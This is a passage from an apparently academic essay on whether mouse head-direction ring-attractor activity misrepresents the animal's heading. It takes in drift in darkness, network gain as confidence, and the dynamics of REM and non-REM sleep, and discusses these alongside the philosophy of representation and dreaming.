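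Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, avoids this requirement by distinguishing having a function from being able to perform it. Devices "sometimes labor under conditions not normal" for what they are supposed to do. For her, normal conditions are those that help explain how a device's predecessors succeeded, and they need not be common. Darkness is ordinary for a mouse, but when its ancestors found their way home in the dark, it was because their bumps had slipped only a little. That condition is missing in our mouse's case. Even if most bumps slipped badly on long dark trips, the ones that did would still have been false.

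On a theory that bases meaning on use, such errors can be frequent, but not so regular that the consumer has adjusted to them. Suppose that every mouse's bump slipped by exactly 36 degrees before every run home, and that the neurons steering the run had evolved to subtract 36. A bump at 126 would then bring a mouse home when its head was at 90. On this theory the bump would mean 90, so it would not be in error.

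Shea likewise distinguishes misrepresentation from malfunction, and he says this is the source of a disagreement with Neander, who ties the two more closely. He points out that an animal can misrepresent and still succeed through luck, as our mouse would if it ran into a wall and followed it to the refuge. It can also represent everything correctly and fail, for example because someone has moved the refuge. Selection can even favour frequent errors, because if missing a danger does much more harm than a false alarm, a well-adapted animal will often represent a danger that isn't there. The mouse, however, gains nothing from drift, which is a side effect of relying on turning signals and noisy neurons when landmarks are unavailable.

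If a theory ties misrepresentation to malfunction, whether a healthy ring can misrepresent depends on what "malfunction" means. If it means a broken part, a healthy ring can't misrepresent, however far it drifts. If it means failing on a particular occasion to do what the system was selected to do, the healthy ring in the example has malfunctioned. The second meaning seems better here. The slip has the same effect on the run home whether it comes from ordinary noise or from an injury, so it would be odd if only the injured mouse misrepresented its heading.

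Christopher Peacocke raises a more radical worry, that correct representation and biological success might diverge completely. Shea answers that such a conflict needs two routes from a state to behaviour, each stabilised in different circumstances, and the homing mouse in the example has only one. Tyler Burge objects instead that theories based on function attribute representation to systems too simple to have it. He reserves the term for states that show constancy, meaning roughly that varied inputs lead to the same state. The ring shows something like this when a card, a smell and a series of turns all bring the bump to the same place. But Burge denies that any purely causal description of this kind is enough, so it remains open whether the ring would satisfy him.

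### Low gain as low confidence

Network gain falls in darkness, and the ring might thereby represent the heading as uncertain. The argument so far assumes that the bump represents the heading as 126 degrees, without any uncertainty. If the ring does represent uncertainty, drift in darkness is not the same mistake as representing a wrong heading with certainty.

Kutschireiter, Basnak and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian inference in ring attractor networks*, show how a ring could do this. In their model the position of the bump, φ, is the best estimate of the heading, and its amplitude, κ, is the certainty of that estimate. When certainty is high, 1/κ is roughly the variance in square radians. Both change over time:

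dφ/dt = av + (κ_z/κ) sin(z − φ)

dκ/dt = −(κ² − κ)/T + κ_z cos(z − φ)

Here v is the turning speed according to the animal's senses, and a is a weight that is close to 1 if those senses are reliable. A landmark indicates heading z with reliability κ_z. T is large if the turning signal is reliable and the head is unlikely to turn much. In the first equation, a landmark shifts the bump more when the bump is uncertain. In the second, a landmark that agrees with the bump raises certainty, and one that points the opposite way lowers it. In darkness κ_z is zero, so only the first term remains, and κ falls towards a low baseline.

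An ordinary ring attractor returns almost immediately to a fixed amplitude after any disturbance, so its amplitude can't track how certain its heading estimate is. In simulations, Kutschireiter and colleagues found that their ring was more accurate than an ordinary one because it gave a new landmark less weight when its estimate was already good. This advantage disappeared when landmarks were very unreliable, and the amplitude then stayed at its baseline and overstated how certain the estimate should be. Noise within the neurons also tends to raise the amplitude, which adds to the overstatement.

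If the real ring works like this, the mouse's state is a probability distribution centred on 126 degrees. With a standard deviation of 30 degrees, it gives the true heading 2.3 times the probability that a blank guess would, so it is somewhat inaccurate but hardly a false claim. With a standard deviation of 6 degrees, it gives the true heading less than a millionth of the probability that a blank guess would, which is a serious error by any standard.

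The second figure may be closer to what an ideal ring would show in this example. At the noise rate used earlier for the invented mouse, two minutes of darkness add a standard deviation of only 6 degrees. The 9 degrees of error due to noise are consistent with that. But the other 27 of the 36 degrees come from a badly calibrated turning signal, and a ring that allows only for noise cannot account for them. Its lower gain would indicate only a little uncertainty when much more was warranted. If gain is treated as confidence, the ring therefore gives an overconfident estimate instead of making a false claim, but it would still misrepresent the heading.

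Some of the mouse data fit this interpretation. During resets, gain is lower when the bump and the returning stripe are further apart, as the cosine in the second equation predicts. Kutschireiter and colleagues also cite mouse recordings in which a higher bump in darkness was slower to move when a landmark appeared.

The timing in Ajabi and colleagues' recordings is less favourable to the idea that gain expresses confidence in the old heading. If it does, gain should have been lower before fast resets than before slow ones. They compared 22 fast resets with 20 slow ones, all of roughly 90 degrees. The two groups had similar gains about a second and a half before the stripe returned (p = 0.62), and the gains differed only afterwards. With so few resets, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

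Gain also depends on things that should not affect confidence in this way. In the dark it was highest when the bump pointed towards the remembered stripe, and it rose when the mouse turned its head faster. Kutschireiter and colleagues call the effect of turning speed puzzling, since turning faster should not make an animal more certain of its heading. The problem is more basic in invertebrates, whose bump does not seem to change size in darkness, according to *Combining Sampling Methods with Attractor Dynamics in Spiking Models of Head-Direction Systems*.

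The drop also seems too small. In van der Goes and colleagues' recordings, the typical shift in preferred direction between two-minute blocks was 1.6 times as large in the dark as in the light. If that ratio reflects the growth in uncertainty, the variance rose by a factor of about 2.6, and an amplitude proportional to certainty should have fallen from 62.5 spikes a second to about 24, but it fell only to 57.6. The comparison is rough, because measurement noise contributes to the shifts and part of each cell's firing may not scale with certainty, but a drop of 8% would still be a very weak signal of increased uncertainty.

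The ring might encode uncertainty in the bump's movement rather than its amplitude. *Combining sampling and attractor dynamics in spiking models of head direction systems*, a later version of the same work, proposes that a less reliable turning signal makes the bump's path more variable, and that downstream circuits could use this jitter to estimate how reliable the signal is. The ring could then represent uncertainty without any change in gain, although an experimenter might mistake the jitter for drift.

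To test the amplitude theory, researchers could sort many dark periods by network gain and check whether the offsets spread more widely when gain is low. They could also bring back a landmark at a fixed distance from the bump and see whether low gain beforehand predicts a faster reset. The most direct test would be to lower the gain artificially without moving the bump. If gain represents confidence and the animal uses it, a mouse about to run home should hesitate, search more widely or rely more on other cues. If the mouse follows the bump's heading just as directly as before, low gain makes no difference to the consumer, and theories that derive content from use would imply that it doesn't represent low confidence.

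## What the ring does during sleep

During sleep, the virtual heading (the angle returned by a decoder fitted to waking activity) can move far around the circle in a few seconds while the head lies still in the nest.

Researchers can find out whether the sleeping cells still behave as a ring and what moves the activity along it, even though they can't check this angle against the head. The results differ between the two main sleep states. In REM sleep, the eyes move rapidly, most muscles are relaxed and brain activity resembles that of waking. In non-REM sleep, brain activity alternates slowly between strong firing and near silence.

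### Which cells fire together

Much of the evidence comes from recordings of seven mice. Researchers put electrodes in the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus in all seven, and also in the postsubiculum in three. They recorded while the mice foraged in an open arena and during about five hours of sleep in the home cage. An average session yielded eight head-direction cells in the thalamus and five in the postsubiculum, which is few for decoding an angle but enough to compare pairs of cells.

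When the mice were awake, cells with preferred directions less than 60 degrees apart tended to fire together. Cells with preferred directions further apart tended to fire at different times, and pairs about 60 degrees apart showed no relationship. The same pattern held in REM and non-REM sleep, even when one cell of the pair was in the thalamus and the other in the cortex. The researchers describe a packet of activity about 60 degrees wide that persists across waking and both kinds of sleep. A sleeping mouse isn't turning its head or seeing landmarks, so connections within the brain must maintain the pattern.

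The recordings from both regions also allowed a stricter test, in which the researchers decoded a virtual heading from the thalamic cells alone and used it to draw a tuning curve for each postsubicular cell during sleep. The decoding did not use the postsubicular cell's own spikes, so the method did not guarantee a match. The sleep curves still closely resembled those measured against the animal's actual head direction during waking. Decoding from the postsubiculum to obtain thalamic tuning curves also worked, though less well, especially in REM sleep and waking.

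The bump moved at about its waking speed in REM sleep and about ten times faster in non-REM sleep, which these researchers call slow-wave sleep. They could estimate the change in speed without decoding an angle, by comparing the firing delays between many pairs of cells in waking and in sleep. If the bump moves at 90 degrees a second, two cells whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart fire about one second apart. At 900 degrees a second, they fire about a tenth of a second apart.

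Hippocampal cells also repeat waking patterns during sleep, at high speed. Neuroscientists call this replay. Strictly, replay means that cells fire together more in sleep after an experience than in sleep before it. The preserved pattern among head-direction cells is much stronger than typical hippocampal replay, but it doesn't meet that definition because it reflects a fixed organisation of the cells rather than a particular journey.

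### A ring in REM sleep, a cone in non-REM sleep

The activity of a whole population of cells can change shape even if pairs of cells keep their relationships. Researchers studied this shape using persistent homology, the method of growing balls around the points of recorded activity and looking for a hole that lasts as the balls grow. The method also counts separate pieces and enclosed hollows, so it can distinguish a ring from more complicated shapes.

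In one waking recording, a single hole appeared and stayed open until the balls were nearly three times as large. No enclosed hollow lasted, which counts against a doughnut-shaped surface or anything more complicated. In REM sleep the points again formed a ring, which lay almost exactly on the waking one when the researchers plotted them together. Rubin and colleagues also found a ring in REM sleep, using a different method on the same published recordings, so their result supports the analysis but adds no data from new animals.

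During REM sleep, the ring also behaves as a ring attractor should. In a REM session from one mouse, the distance the virtual heading moved did not depend on its starting direction, and across ten sessions the heading visited all directions about equally. In darkness, by contrast, Ajabi and colleagues saw the bump return towards an earlier orientation. A similar pull could still exist in REM sleep if its direction varied between sessions, because averaging the sessions would hide it.

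States off the ring tended to move back towards it. An attractor would produce this, but recording noise probably contributes. If a point lies off the ring only because a few cells happened to fire extra spikes, the next point will usually lie closer to the ring even if nothing pulls the network back.

In non-REM sleep, the points formed a cone, and persistent homology found no lasting hole. The position around the cone still corresponds to a direction and closely matches the angle that waking decoders return. The distance from the tip corresponds to the total activity of the population. When the population is most active, it is close to the waking ring, which forms the rim of the cone. As activity falls, the population passes through smaller and smaller rings until it is almost silent, at the tip. The cone has no hole because a loop drawn round it can slide down to the tip and shrink to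 a point, even though every level of activity above silence has its own ring.

The loop-shaped topology therefore survives REM sleep but not non-REM sleep, even though the pair correlations survive both. These findings are compatible because pair correlations mainly show how activity is distributed among the cells when they fire. A bump can keep its width and its position among the cells while its height rises and falls. Dividing each state by its total activity would restore something like a ring when the cells are firing, but only by removing the second dimension from the data.

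The one-second bins in which the researchers counted spikes for persistent homology are unlikely to explain the whole cone. A non-REM bump can cross much of the ring in a second, so averaging over its path would move points towards the middle and could fill the hole. But the cone also appears in firing rates smoothed over about a tenth of a second, where a point's distance from the tip follows the population's total firing rate. Averaging over headings would not produce that relationship.

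In a ring attractor model, lowering and raising the inputs to all the cells together is enough to turn the ring into a cone, because the bump of activity falls and rises with them. In waking and REM sleep, the overall drive seems to stay near one level, which keeps the bump at a fixed height. In non-REM sleep, something releases that constraint, and how far activity then falls varies between animals. Of the three mice with recordings good enough for detailed decoding, one had so little activity during non-REM sleep that the researchers could not decode a useful path.

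### What a waking decoder hides

Because a waking decoder largely ignores total activity, it projects every state on the cone outwards to the rim, even when the population was nearly silent. The resulting errors add noise to the virtual heading and can also make an orderly movement look erratic.

Seen from above, the cone is a disc with silence at the centre and the waking ring at the edge. In an invented example, the population's activity crosses the disc in a straight line at constant speed. The disc has a radius of 1, the path passes 0.1 from the centre, and each step covers 0.4.

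| Moment | Distance from silence | Decoded angle | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.7° | – |
| 2 | 0.61 | 9.5° | 4° |
| 3 | 0.22 | 26.6° | 17° |
| 4 | 0.22 | 153.4° | 127° |
| 5 | 0.61 | 170.5° | 17° |
| 6 | 1.00 | 174.3° | 4° |

The population activity moves the same distance at every step, but the decoded heading barely changes, then jumps by 127 degrees, then barely changes again. If the activity instead moved straight outwards from the centre, the decoded heading would not change. A researcher who saw only the angles could easily conclude that the heading was jumping at random.

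During non-REM sleep, movement on the cone alternates between two patterns, although studies that used waking decoders found little order in how the heading moved. The activity wanders within a small region for a few hundred milliseconds, then sweeps across the cone, mostly keeping its direction from one moment to the next. During a sweep, the squared distance from the starting point grows with the square of the elapsed time, whereas in a random walk it grows in proportion to the elapsed time. The sweeps are about eight times as fast as movements in waking, which is close to the tenfold speed estimated from pairs of cells, though that estimate averages over all of non-REM sleep.

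Sweeps are more common when the thalamus shows stronger electrical rhythms at around 12 cycles a second. These rhythms are typical of sleep spindles, short bursts of brain waves that tend to coincide with sharp-wave ripples in the hippocampus. According to *Precise coupling of the thalamic head-direction system to hippocampal ripples*, hippocampal activity patterns from exploration recur during non-REM sleep and retrace the animal's routes, and this replay is associated with sharp-wave ripples. The sweeps might therefore be the head-direction system's part in the replay. To show this, researchers would have to find that a sweep's direction matches that of the route being replayed at that moment, which would be much stronger evidence than a shared rhythm.

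The attractor model can reproduce the sweeps only if an input pushes the bump in one direction for about a fifth of a second. Changes in overall drive alter the bump's height but don't move it around the ring.

### Where the non-REM pattern comes from

The thalamus receives its heading signal from the lateral mammillary nuclei, which many models place within the circuit that generates it. Viejo (2022), in *Thalamic head-direction cells are organized irrespective of their inputs*, recorded mammillary cells during exploration and sleep to test the simplest explanation of the preserved thalamic pattern, that the thalamus copies a bump that survives upstream. In REM sleep, the mammillary cells kept exactly the coordination they had in waking. In non-REM sleep, their coordination weakened, partly because they began to fire in synchrony regardless of their preferred directions. Thalamic cells recorded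 at the same time kept their coordination.

Viejo concludes that the circuit formed by the thalamus and cortex can support attractor dynamics independently of its inputs. Thalamic head-direction cells do not excite one another directly, but they could interact through inhibitory cells in the neighbouring reticular nucleus or through the loop to the postsubiculum and back.

The mammillary signal might still contribute. Each mammillary cell's activity may combine a burst shared by all the cells with a small directional part. The shared burst would make every pair fire together, hiding the directional part in the correlations. If inhibition in the thalamus cancels the shared burst, the directional part could still shape the thalamic bump. Silencing the mammillary cells during non-REM sleep would help show whether it does. The report is only a conference abstract and gives no numbers, so it is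 hard to judge how much coordination the mammillary cells lost.

### A random walk in REM sleep

The ring is easier to interpret in REM sleep because total activity hardly varies and the waking decoder does not have to collapse extra dimensions of activity. The remaining question is how the heading moves around the ring.

When an awake mouse turns its head, it usually keeps turning the same way for a moment, so over short intervals the squared change in heading grows with the square of time. In REM sleep, the squared change grew in direct proportion to time. Correlations in the heading's direction of movement lasted about 38 milliseconds, compared with 96 in waking. These properties, along with the small size of the steps, are characteristic of an unbiased random walk.

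The diffusion constant D is the variance added to the virtual heading per second, so the variance after t seconds is Dt. The researchers estimated D in three mice at 0.52, 1.1 and 1.3 square radians per second. At 1.1, the standard deviation after one second is √1.1 = 1.05 radians, or 60 degrees, so the heading would be more than 60 degrees from its starting point in about a third of cases. For the other two mice, the standard deviations are 41 and 65 degrees. After five seconds, the heading would be almost unrelated to its starting point. Drift in darkness is much slower. In the recordings of van der Goes and colleagues, it typically took minutes to reach tens of degrees.

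The random walk also complicates the claim that the bump moves at its waking speed in REM sleep. With D at 1.1, the bump typically moves 19 degrees in a tenth of a second, or 190 degrees a second. Over one second it typically moves only 60 degrees, because many of the small steps cancel out. Its average speed therefore depends on the interval over which it is measured, and can match that of a turning head over one interval but not another.

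Decoding errors could make the bump seem to move more than it does, especially over the first 200 milliseconds of movement, the only part the researchers used to fit D. But during waking, the decoded angle spread out over similarly short intervals much as the measured head angle did. Decoding errors are therefore unlikely to account for most of the movement in REM sleep, unless the decoder is considerably noisier then.

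The measured D is probably too large to come mainly from independent noise in the neurons, which moves the bump very little in a large ring. In a model matched to the data, such noise produced a diffusion constant 20 to 50 times smaller than the measured one. It would spread the heading by only about 8 to 13 degrees in a second, instead of 60.

Making each neuron noisier would not explain the measured diffusion, because the extra noise would mostly distort the bump and push activity off the ring, while activity in REM sleep stays close to it. An input that excites the cells on one side of the bump and inhibits those on the other, as turning signals do in waking, moves the bump much more efficiently. The model matched the measured diffusion when it received a fluctuating input of this kind, about as strong as the signal from head turns in waking. So the bump seems to move in REM sleep because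 the ring still receives something like a turning signal, although the head is not turning.

### Eye movements and virtual turns

Senzai and Scanziani found a possible sign of such a signal in the eyes. Mice sometimes sleep with their eyes open, so the researchers could film the pupils of six mice with head-mounted cameras while recording the thalamic ring with electrodes. When awake, mice quickly move both eyes in the direction they are turning their heads. The direction of 95.2% of these movements matched the turn decoded from the ring.

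In 68 minutes of REM sleep, the cameras recorded 6,689 rapid eye movements, often in quick succession. The team first selected the 330 in which both eyes moved at least two degrees in the same direction after at least 400 milliseconds without an eye movement. When the eyes moved clockwise in these, the virtual heading tended to move clockwise too. This match in direction held in each of the six mice. Larger eye movements also accompanied larger virtual turns.

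Eye movements that came sooner after a previous one mostly went against the direction of the virtual turn. Senzai and Scanziani interpret them as bringing the eyes back to the centre while the virtual heading continues to turn. An awake mouse also recentres its eyes during a turn, but through reflexes that respond to movement of the head and of the visual scene, neither of which is available in sleep. The largest of the later eye movements, those over 10 degrees, again matched the direction of the virtual turn. Pooling all eye movements would therefore have obscured their relationship to the heading, which is opposite for small and large ones.

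Senzai and Scanziani conclude that the shifts are part of a coordinated "virtual navigation" by the sleeping brain, not an uncorrelated random walk of the head-direction system. This is mostly compatible with the diffusion result, because "random" can mean either that a path's earlier steps don't predict its later ones or that its steps aren't coordinated with anything else. A random walk only has to be random in the first sense. If someone turns a compass needle left or right according to a series of coin tosses, the needle performs a random walk, but we could predict every step from a record of the tosses.

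We can write the same idea as an equation for the virtual heading φ:

dφ/dt = σ[ρc(t) + √(1 − ρ²) n(t)]

Here c(t) is a rapidly fluctuating command that also moves the eyes, n(t) is an independent fluctuation that affects only the ring, and both have the same strength. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the command's share of the heading's movement. The variance of the heading grows as σ²t for any ρ, so measuring diffusion gives σ² but not ρ. The eye movements, however, indicate that ρ is greater than zero. The two results support each other, since the diffusion was too large for independent neural noise, which suggests a shared input.

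The equation does not remove every difference. If virtual turns lasted as long as waking ones and filled REM sleep, the heading would have shown more persistence than it did. The commands may be too brief for this, or sustained turns may be rare. Senzai and Scanziani measured each virtual turn over 400 milliseconds, so the windows around the 330 selected eye movements add up to 132 seconds, about 3% of the REM sleep they recorded. Coordinated turns in such a small part of REM sleep could easily disappear in an average over all of it. The later eye movements extend the evidence to more of the sleep period, but their relationship to the heading is less simple.

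Researchers could test this by measuring diffusion separately in periods with and without eye movements. If shared commands cause most of the movement, the heading should diffuse much more slowly when the eyes are still, unless some commands reach the ring without reaching the eyes. They could also check whether one virtual turn predicts the next over several seconds. Coordination between eyes and heading shows that the turns involve more of the brain than just the ring, but not that they form a route.

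### Turn commands in a motionless animal

The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that issues commands for orienting the head and eyes, is a plausible source of the shared signal. *The brain simulates actions and their consequences during REM sleep* (Senzai and Scanziani, 2024, preprint) reports recordings from 350 neurons there, all on the left side, in eight mice. About half changed their firing when the awake animal turned its head, and most of those fired more for clockwise turns. When many of these clockwise cells fired together, the mouse became 2.4 times as likely to turn clockwise.

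The same groups of cells fired together in REM sleep, in bursts of about the same length and strength as in waking. The animal did not turn, because the brain blocks most muscle activity in REM sleep. In five mice, a second electrode in the thalamus let the team compare these bursts with the virtual heading. Of 79 turn cells, 61 changed their firing around virtual turns, and the cells tended to prefer the same direction asleep as awake. Virtual turns were also larger around spikes within bursts than around other spikes.

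Bursts in the colliculus may be more closely tied to movements of the bump than these recordings suggest. When the mouse was awake, the decoder detected only about half of the mouse's actual head turns within 200 milliseconds of their start. If it misses as many virtual turns in sleep, a burst will often seem to have had no effect even though the bump moved.

A third brain area could have driven both the colliculus and the ring, so Senzai and Scanziani also disturbed the colliculus directly during sleep. They conclude that its commands shift the internal heading as if the animal had turned. The diffusion measurements had seemed to require such an input. A command that never reaches the muscles can apparently move the bump, so the ring doesn't need a signal from the inner ear to make a turn. How the command travels from the colliculus to the ring is less clear, and the sequence of commands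 could be random.

### Directions that alternate

Besides the virtual heading, another directional signal continues in sleep. Vollan and colleagues recorded nine of their rats asleep to test whether the parasubicular cells that point alternately left and right in waking still do so in sleep. The recordings averaged 99 minutes of sleep per rat, about 11% of it REM.

The alternation continued in REM sleep. The team compared the directions decoded at three successive peaks of activity, and in 70.1% of cases the direction moved one way and then back. Steps in a random walk would reverse only half the time. Grid cells recorded at the same time produced short sweeps of position, which also alternated. These sweeps pointed, on average, within about 18 degrees of the decoded direction. They branched off a slower imagined path that extended over several metres in tens of seconds.

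In non-REM sleep the regular alternation almost vanished, with reversals in only 52.4% of cases. Direction cells and grid cells were still coordinated in short bursts. Grid sweeps accompanied 30% of the peaks in directional activity and pointed on average within about 14 degrees of the decoded direction. As in the thalamus, activity could still move in an organised way during non-REM sleep without the waking rhythm.

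These results don't contradict the random walk in the thalamus, because the alternating cells are not classical head-direction cells. But they show that a directional signal in REM sleep can have a reliable order from one step to the next. The real head direction can't serve as the reference for left and right during sleep, so Vollan and colleagues used a smoothed version of the decoded direction instead. Recording the thalamus and the parasubiculum in the same sleeping rats would show whether the thalamic bump follows that smoothed direction, and whether the alternating cells point to its left and right in turn, as they do around the real head direction when the rats are awake.

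## Whether sleep activity is error, simulation or activity without content

A mouse is asleep with its head pointing at 90 degrees. During REM sleep, the decoder returns a virtual heading of 210 degrees. One could say that the ring misrepresents the head's direction by 120 degrees. Or the ring could be simulating a turn, with 210 degrees as the direction the head would point after the turn. The bump of activity might instead keep its daytime meaning without indicating any actual heading, like a road sign stored in a depot. Or it might have no meaning and drift only because of how the cells in the ring are connected.

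The cells fire the same way under all four accounts, so a better decoder can't show which is correct. REM and non-REM sleep need separate treatment because the evidence that the bump responds to commands to turn comes only from REM sleep.

### Error about a head that lies still

If an awake mouse paralysed by a drug tried to turn right, a copy of the command would reach the ring and move the bump while the head stayed still. It seems natural to call that bump wrong. In REM sleep the brain itself blocks the muscles, and the bump seems to move for the same reason. Senzai and Scanziani injected tetrodotoxin, which stops neurons from firing, into the right superior colliculus of mice. Each colliculus mainly drives turns towards the opposite side, so the injection left the commands for clockwise turns largely unopposed. As soon as the mice entered REM sleep, clockwise virtual turns became more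 common relative to anticlockwise ones, and they added up to full circles. If the bump's function is to follow the head, all of that movement is error.

If the virtual heading wanders evenly round the circle during REM sleep, it is within 10 degrees of the true heading 5.6% of the time by chance (20 degrees out of 360), or 3 minutes and 20 seconds in every hour. The average error would be 90 degrees, the same as for blind guessing. In the earlier example of drift in darkness, noise alone would leave the bump within 10 degrees of the true heading 90% of the time after two minutes.

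However, chance-level accuracy doesn't rule out error. If an awake mouse spent ten hours in the dark at the same noise rate, with nothing to correct its bump, the bump would be within 10 degrees of the mouse's true heading only about 8% of the time. We would still call the bump wrong, because a mouse that steered by it would usually run the wrong way, and would get home on the rare occasions when it was right.

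A chance match makes no such difference in sleep, because the mouse doesn't move and no known circuit responds to the match when the bump passes 90 degrees. Rare successes are enough on Millikan's theory, but only if they help explain why the device exists. Nobody has suggested how a mouse benefits from activity that matches its head direction by chance for 200 seconds an hour.

The brain also seems to stop correcting the bump. Senzai and Scanziani suggest that the awake brain may predict the effect of a turn command before the head moves. It would then need a signal of the difference between the predicted and the actual turn. They reason that REM sleep must mute this signal, because otherwise it would keep pulling the virtual heading back to the real one. A simple equation shows how researchers could check:

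dφ/dt = c(t) + K[z(t) − φ]

Here φ is the heading given by the bump, c(t) is the turning speed that the motor commands would produce, z(t) is the heading according to the senses, and K is the strength of the correction. Suppose the commands alone would make the bump diffuse at 1.1 square radians per second, as it did in one mouse. With K at zero, the bump is within 10 degrees of the true heading 5.6% of the time, which is the chance level. A correction with a time constant of one second would hold the bump to a standard deviation of about 42 degrees around the true heading and raise that share to 19%.

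The even spread of virtual headings across pooled REM sessions does not rule out such a correction, because the mice may have slept facing different ways. Researchers could measure each virtual heading relative to the direction the sleeping mouse faced, using the bump's alignment just before sleep. If the bump favoured that direction, the case for error would be much stronger.

The paralysed mouse also differs from the sleeping one because it may act on the displaced heading when the drug wears off, although a mouse that wakes in a dark nest might do the same if the bump stays where REM sleep left it. The bump would then be wrong from the moment the waking mouse began to steer by it, but that would not make its positions during sleep errors.

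### Simulation and the absent object

Some philosophers think activity that occurs when its object is absent is a mark of representation. In *Representational Genera* (1991), John Haugeland argued that a plant whose leaves follow the sun need not represent the sun, because the sun itself can guide them. On his account, a system needs a representation when it must adjust its behaviour to something that is not reliably present to it. It then uses a stand-in, which belongs to a wider scheme of possible stand-ins. The ring has such a scheme, and its activity in sleep does not depend on the animal's actual heading.

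But Haugeland also requires a stand-in to guide behaviour in place of the absent thing. The bump does this when a mouse runs home in the dark, whereas it has no movement to guide when the mouse is asleep. The absence of the thing is, by itself, little evidence that the activity represents it, since a faulty doorbell also rings when no one is there.

Rick Grush's *The emulation theory of representation* (2004) gives activity without an object a more definite role. He describes an emulator, a circuit that receives a copy of each motor command and predicts the resulting sensory signals. While the animal moves, the brain corrects the emulator by comparing its predictions with the actual signals. The brain can also block the command before it reaches the muscles and run the emulator without correction, which is how Grush explains mental imagery. Running the emulator without correction amounts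 to setting K to zero in the equation.

REM sleep comes close to this arrangement, since turn commands from the colliculus move the bump although the muscles don't turn the head. The inner ear therefore detects no turn. The eyes do move, but mouse eye muscles lack the sense organs that would detect the movement. Senzai and Scanziani therefore suggest that the ring receives copies of the motor commands. They propose that these copies arrive through the brainstem or the cortex, since the colliculus has no direct connection to the thalamic nucleus they recorded.

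They consider the simulation quite accurate, mainly because the turn cells behave similarly around real and virtual turns. Eye movements in REM sleep match those in waking less closely. In Senzai and Scanziani's earlier recordings, rapid eye movements in REM sleep averaged 5.1 degrees, against 9.7 for the corresponding movements in waking, and were about twice as frequent. A simulation need not reproduce everything, but it is still unknown whether a virtual turn has the same time course as a real one.

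Cummins's distinction between content and target explains how a simulation during sleep could differ from the actual head direction without being in error. The bump's content could be a heading of 210 degrees, while its target is the heading in an imagined situation. But if the imagined heading is whatever heading the bump represents, the bump can never be wrong. Attributing this content would then be as uninformative as saying that a drifting bump is correct relative to a reference frame that drifts with it.

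The independent standard for an emulator is the movement the command would have produced if the muscles had carried it out. Suppose a command that turns the head by 50 degrees when the animal is awake moves the bump by only 30 degrees during sleep. The simulated turn is then 20 degrees too small, even though the real head hasn't moved.

However, this standard applies to the turn, not the heading. If every virtual heading during sleep had been shifted by 90 degrees, the virtual turns would have been the same size and the simulation just as good. The colliculus experiments are therefore evidence that the bump's movement could mean "a turn of 50 degrees to the right", but not that its position means "210 degrees".

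A heading can be simulated only relative to simulated surroundings. Rats may have something like these surroundings, since Vollan and colleagues found that their grid cells trace an imagined path during REM sleep. If the thalamic bump gives the direction of travel along that path, the simulated heading would no longer match the path if the bump alone were rotated. That would be a reason to assign content to the bump's position.

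### Dreams as beliefs or imaginings

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about human dreams. Descartes's worry that he might be dreaming suggests that dreamers have false beliefs, as when a man lying in bed believes he is sitting by the fire. Ernest Sosa (2005) and Jonathan Ichikawa (2009) argued that dreaming is closer to imagining. Someone who merely imagines sitting by the fire isn't mistaken about where he is.

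Dreamers can be terrified, rarely notice that the events are unreal, and often say on waking that they had believed them. These facts support the view that dreams involve false beliefs. But beliefs normally respond to evidence and lead to action. Someone who flees a bear in a dream usually stays in bed, and on waking she forgets about the bear without checking the room for it.

Defenders of the belief view can reply that only paralysis stops dreamers from acting on their dreams. Some patients lose part of this paralysis and act out their dreams, and Senzai and Scanziani cite studies in which at least some of these patients' eye movements matched the direction of the acts. Dream activity can evidently drive movement when the muscles aren't paralyzed. But people also act out scenes when they are only pretending, so acting out a dream doesn't prove that the dreamer believes it.

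It is much less clear whether rapid eye movements reveal what healthy people dream. Early studies found links between the eye movements just before waking and the dreams people reported, but other studies failed to reproduce these links. People blind from birth also have rapid eye movements, although they report no visual dreams. Mice can't report dreams, and their virtual headings don't show that they dream.

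The dispute is still useful here because both sides can agree that the dreamer represents a bear while disagreeing about whether she believes one is there. By analogy, the bump could represent 210 degrees without misrepresenting the direction of the real head. Whether it misrepresents that direction would depend on how the rest of the brain uses the bump, just as the difference between belief and imagination depends partly on the role each plays in a person's mental life.

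### Meaning without a claim

Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. A road sign that reads "Paris 40 km" keeps its meaning in a depot 300 km from Paris, but it is not false there, because nobody has put it up to inform anyone. The activity bump during sleep might likewise keep its waking content without functioning as an assertion about the head's direction.

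Ring activity in sleep may keep the content it has in waking. The cells guide the animal while it is awake, and a biological function doesn't lapse whenever an organ is idle. When the mouse wakes, its brain doesn't have to relearn which direction each position of the activity bump represents. Retained content would explain why a decoder fitted to waking activity gives readings in sleep that seem to make sense, even if the brain isn't running a simulation or using the signal at the time.

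Ring activity may keep only part of its content during sleep. While the animal is awake, landmarks tie each position of the activity bump to a direction in the room, but nothing maintains that pairing during sleep. The sleeping ring clearly keeps the angles between its positions. The surviving content might therefore be "30 degrees to the right of the previous direction", without any particular direction in the room.

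It is also hard to test whether a bump that nothing uses has content. Someone who thinks the bump has unasserted content and someone who thinks it has none would expect the same behaviour from the mouse. They disagree about whether the ring's past use is enough to give the bump content now. Young animals help clarify this disagreement because their rings have little or no past use.

### Rings before they have a use

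The strongest argument for content-free dynamics is that the ring keeps its shape even when it has nothing to represent. In the preprint *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) recorded large groups of entorhinal cells in rat pups and found ring-like manifolds by the ninth day after birth and the doughnut-shaped manifolds of grid cells a day later. At that age the pups' eyes and ears are closed, and they can't stand upright or explore. The activity began to align with landmarks when the pups started to explore, at about 15 or 16 days, and the cells' firing was stable by three weeks.

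Head-direction cells are unreliable at first. *The Development of the Head Direction System before Eye Opening* (Tan, Bassett and colleagues, 2015) reports finding them in the thalamus and presubiculum of 12-day-old rats, whose eyelids were still fused. The cells' preferred directions were more stable than chance within a session, but not between sessions. On the day the eyes opened, 48% of the thalamic cells qualified as head-direction cells, up from 22% the day before. From the next day, a visual landmark reliably controlled the preferred directions. In another laboratory's recordings from pups aged 11 days and older, preferred directions changed completely between sessions, but the angles between different cells' directions stayed the same.

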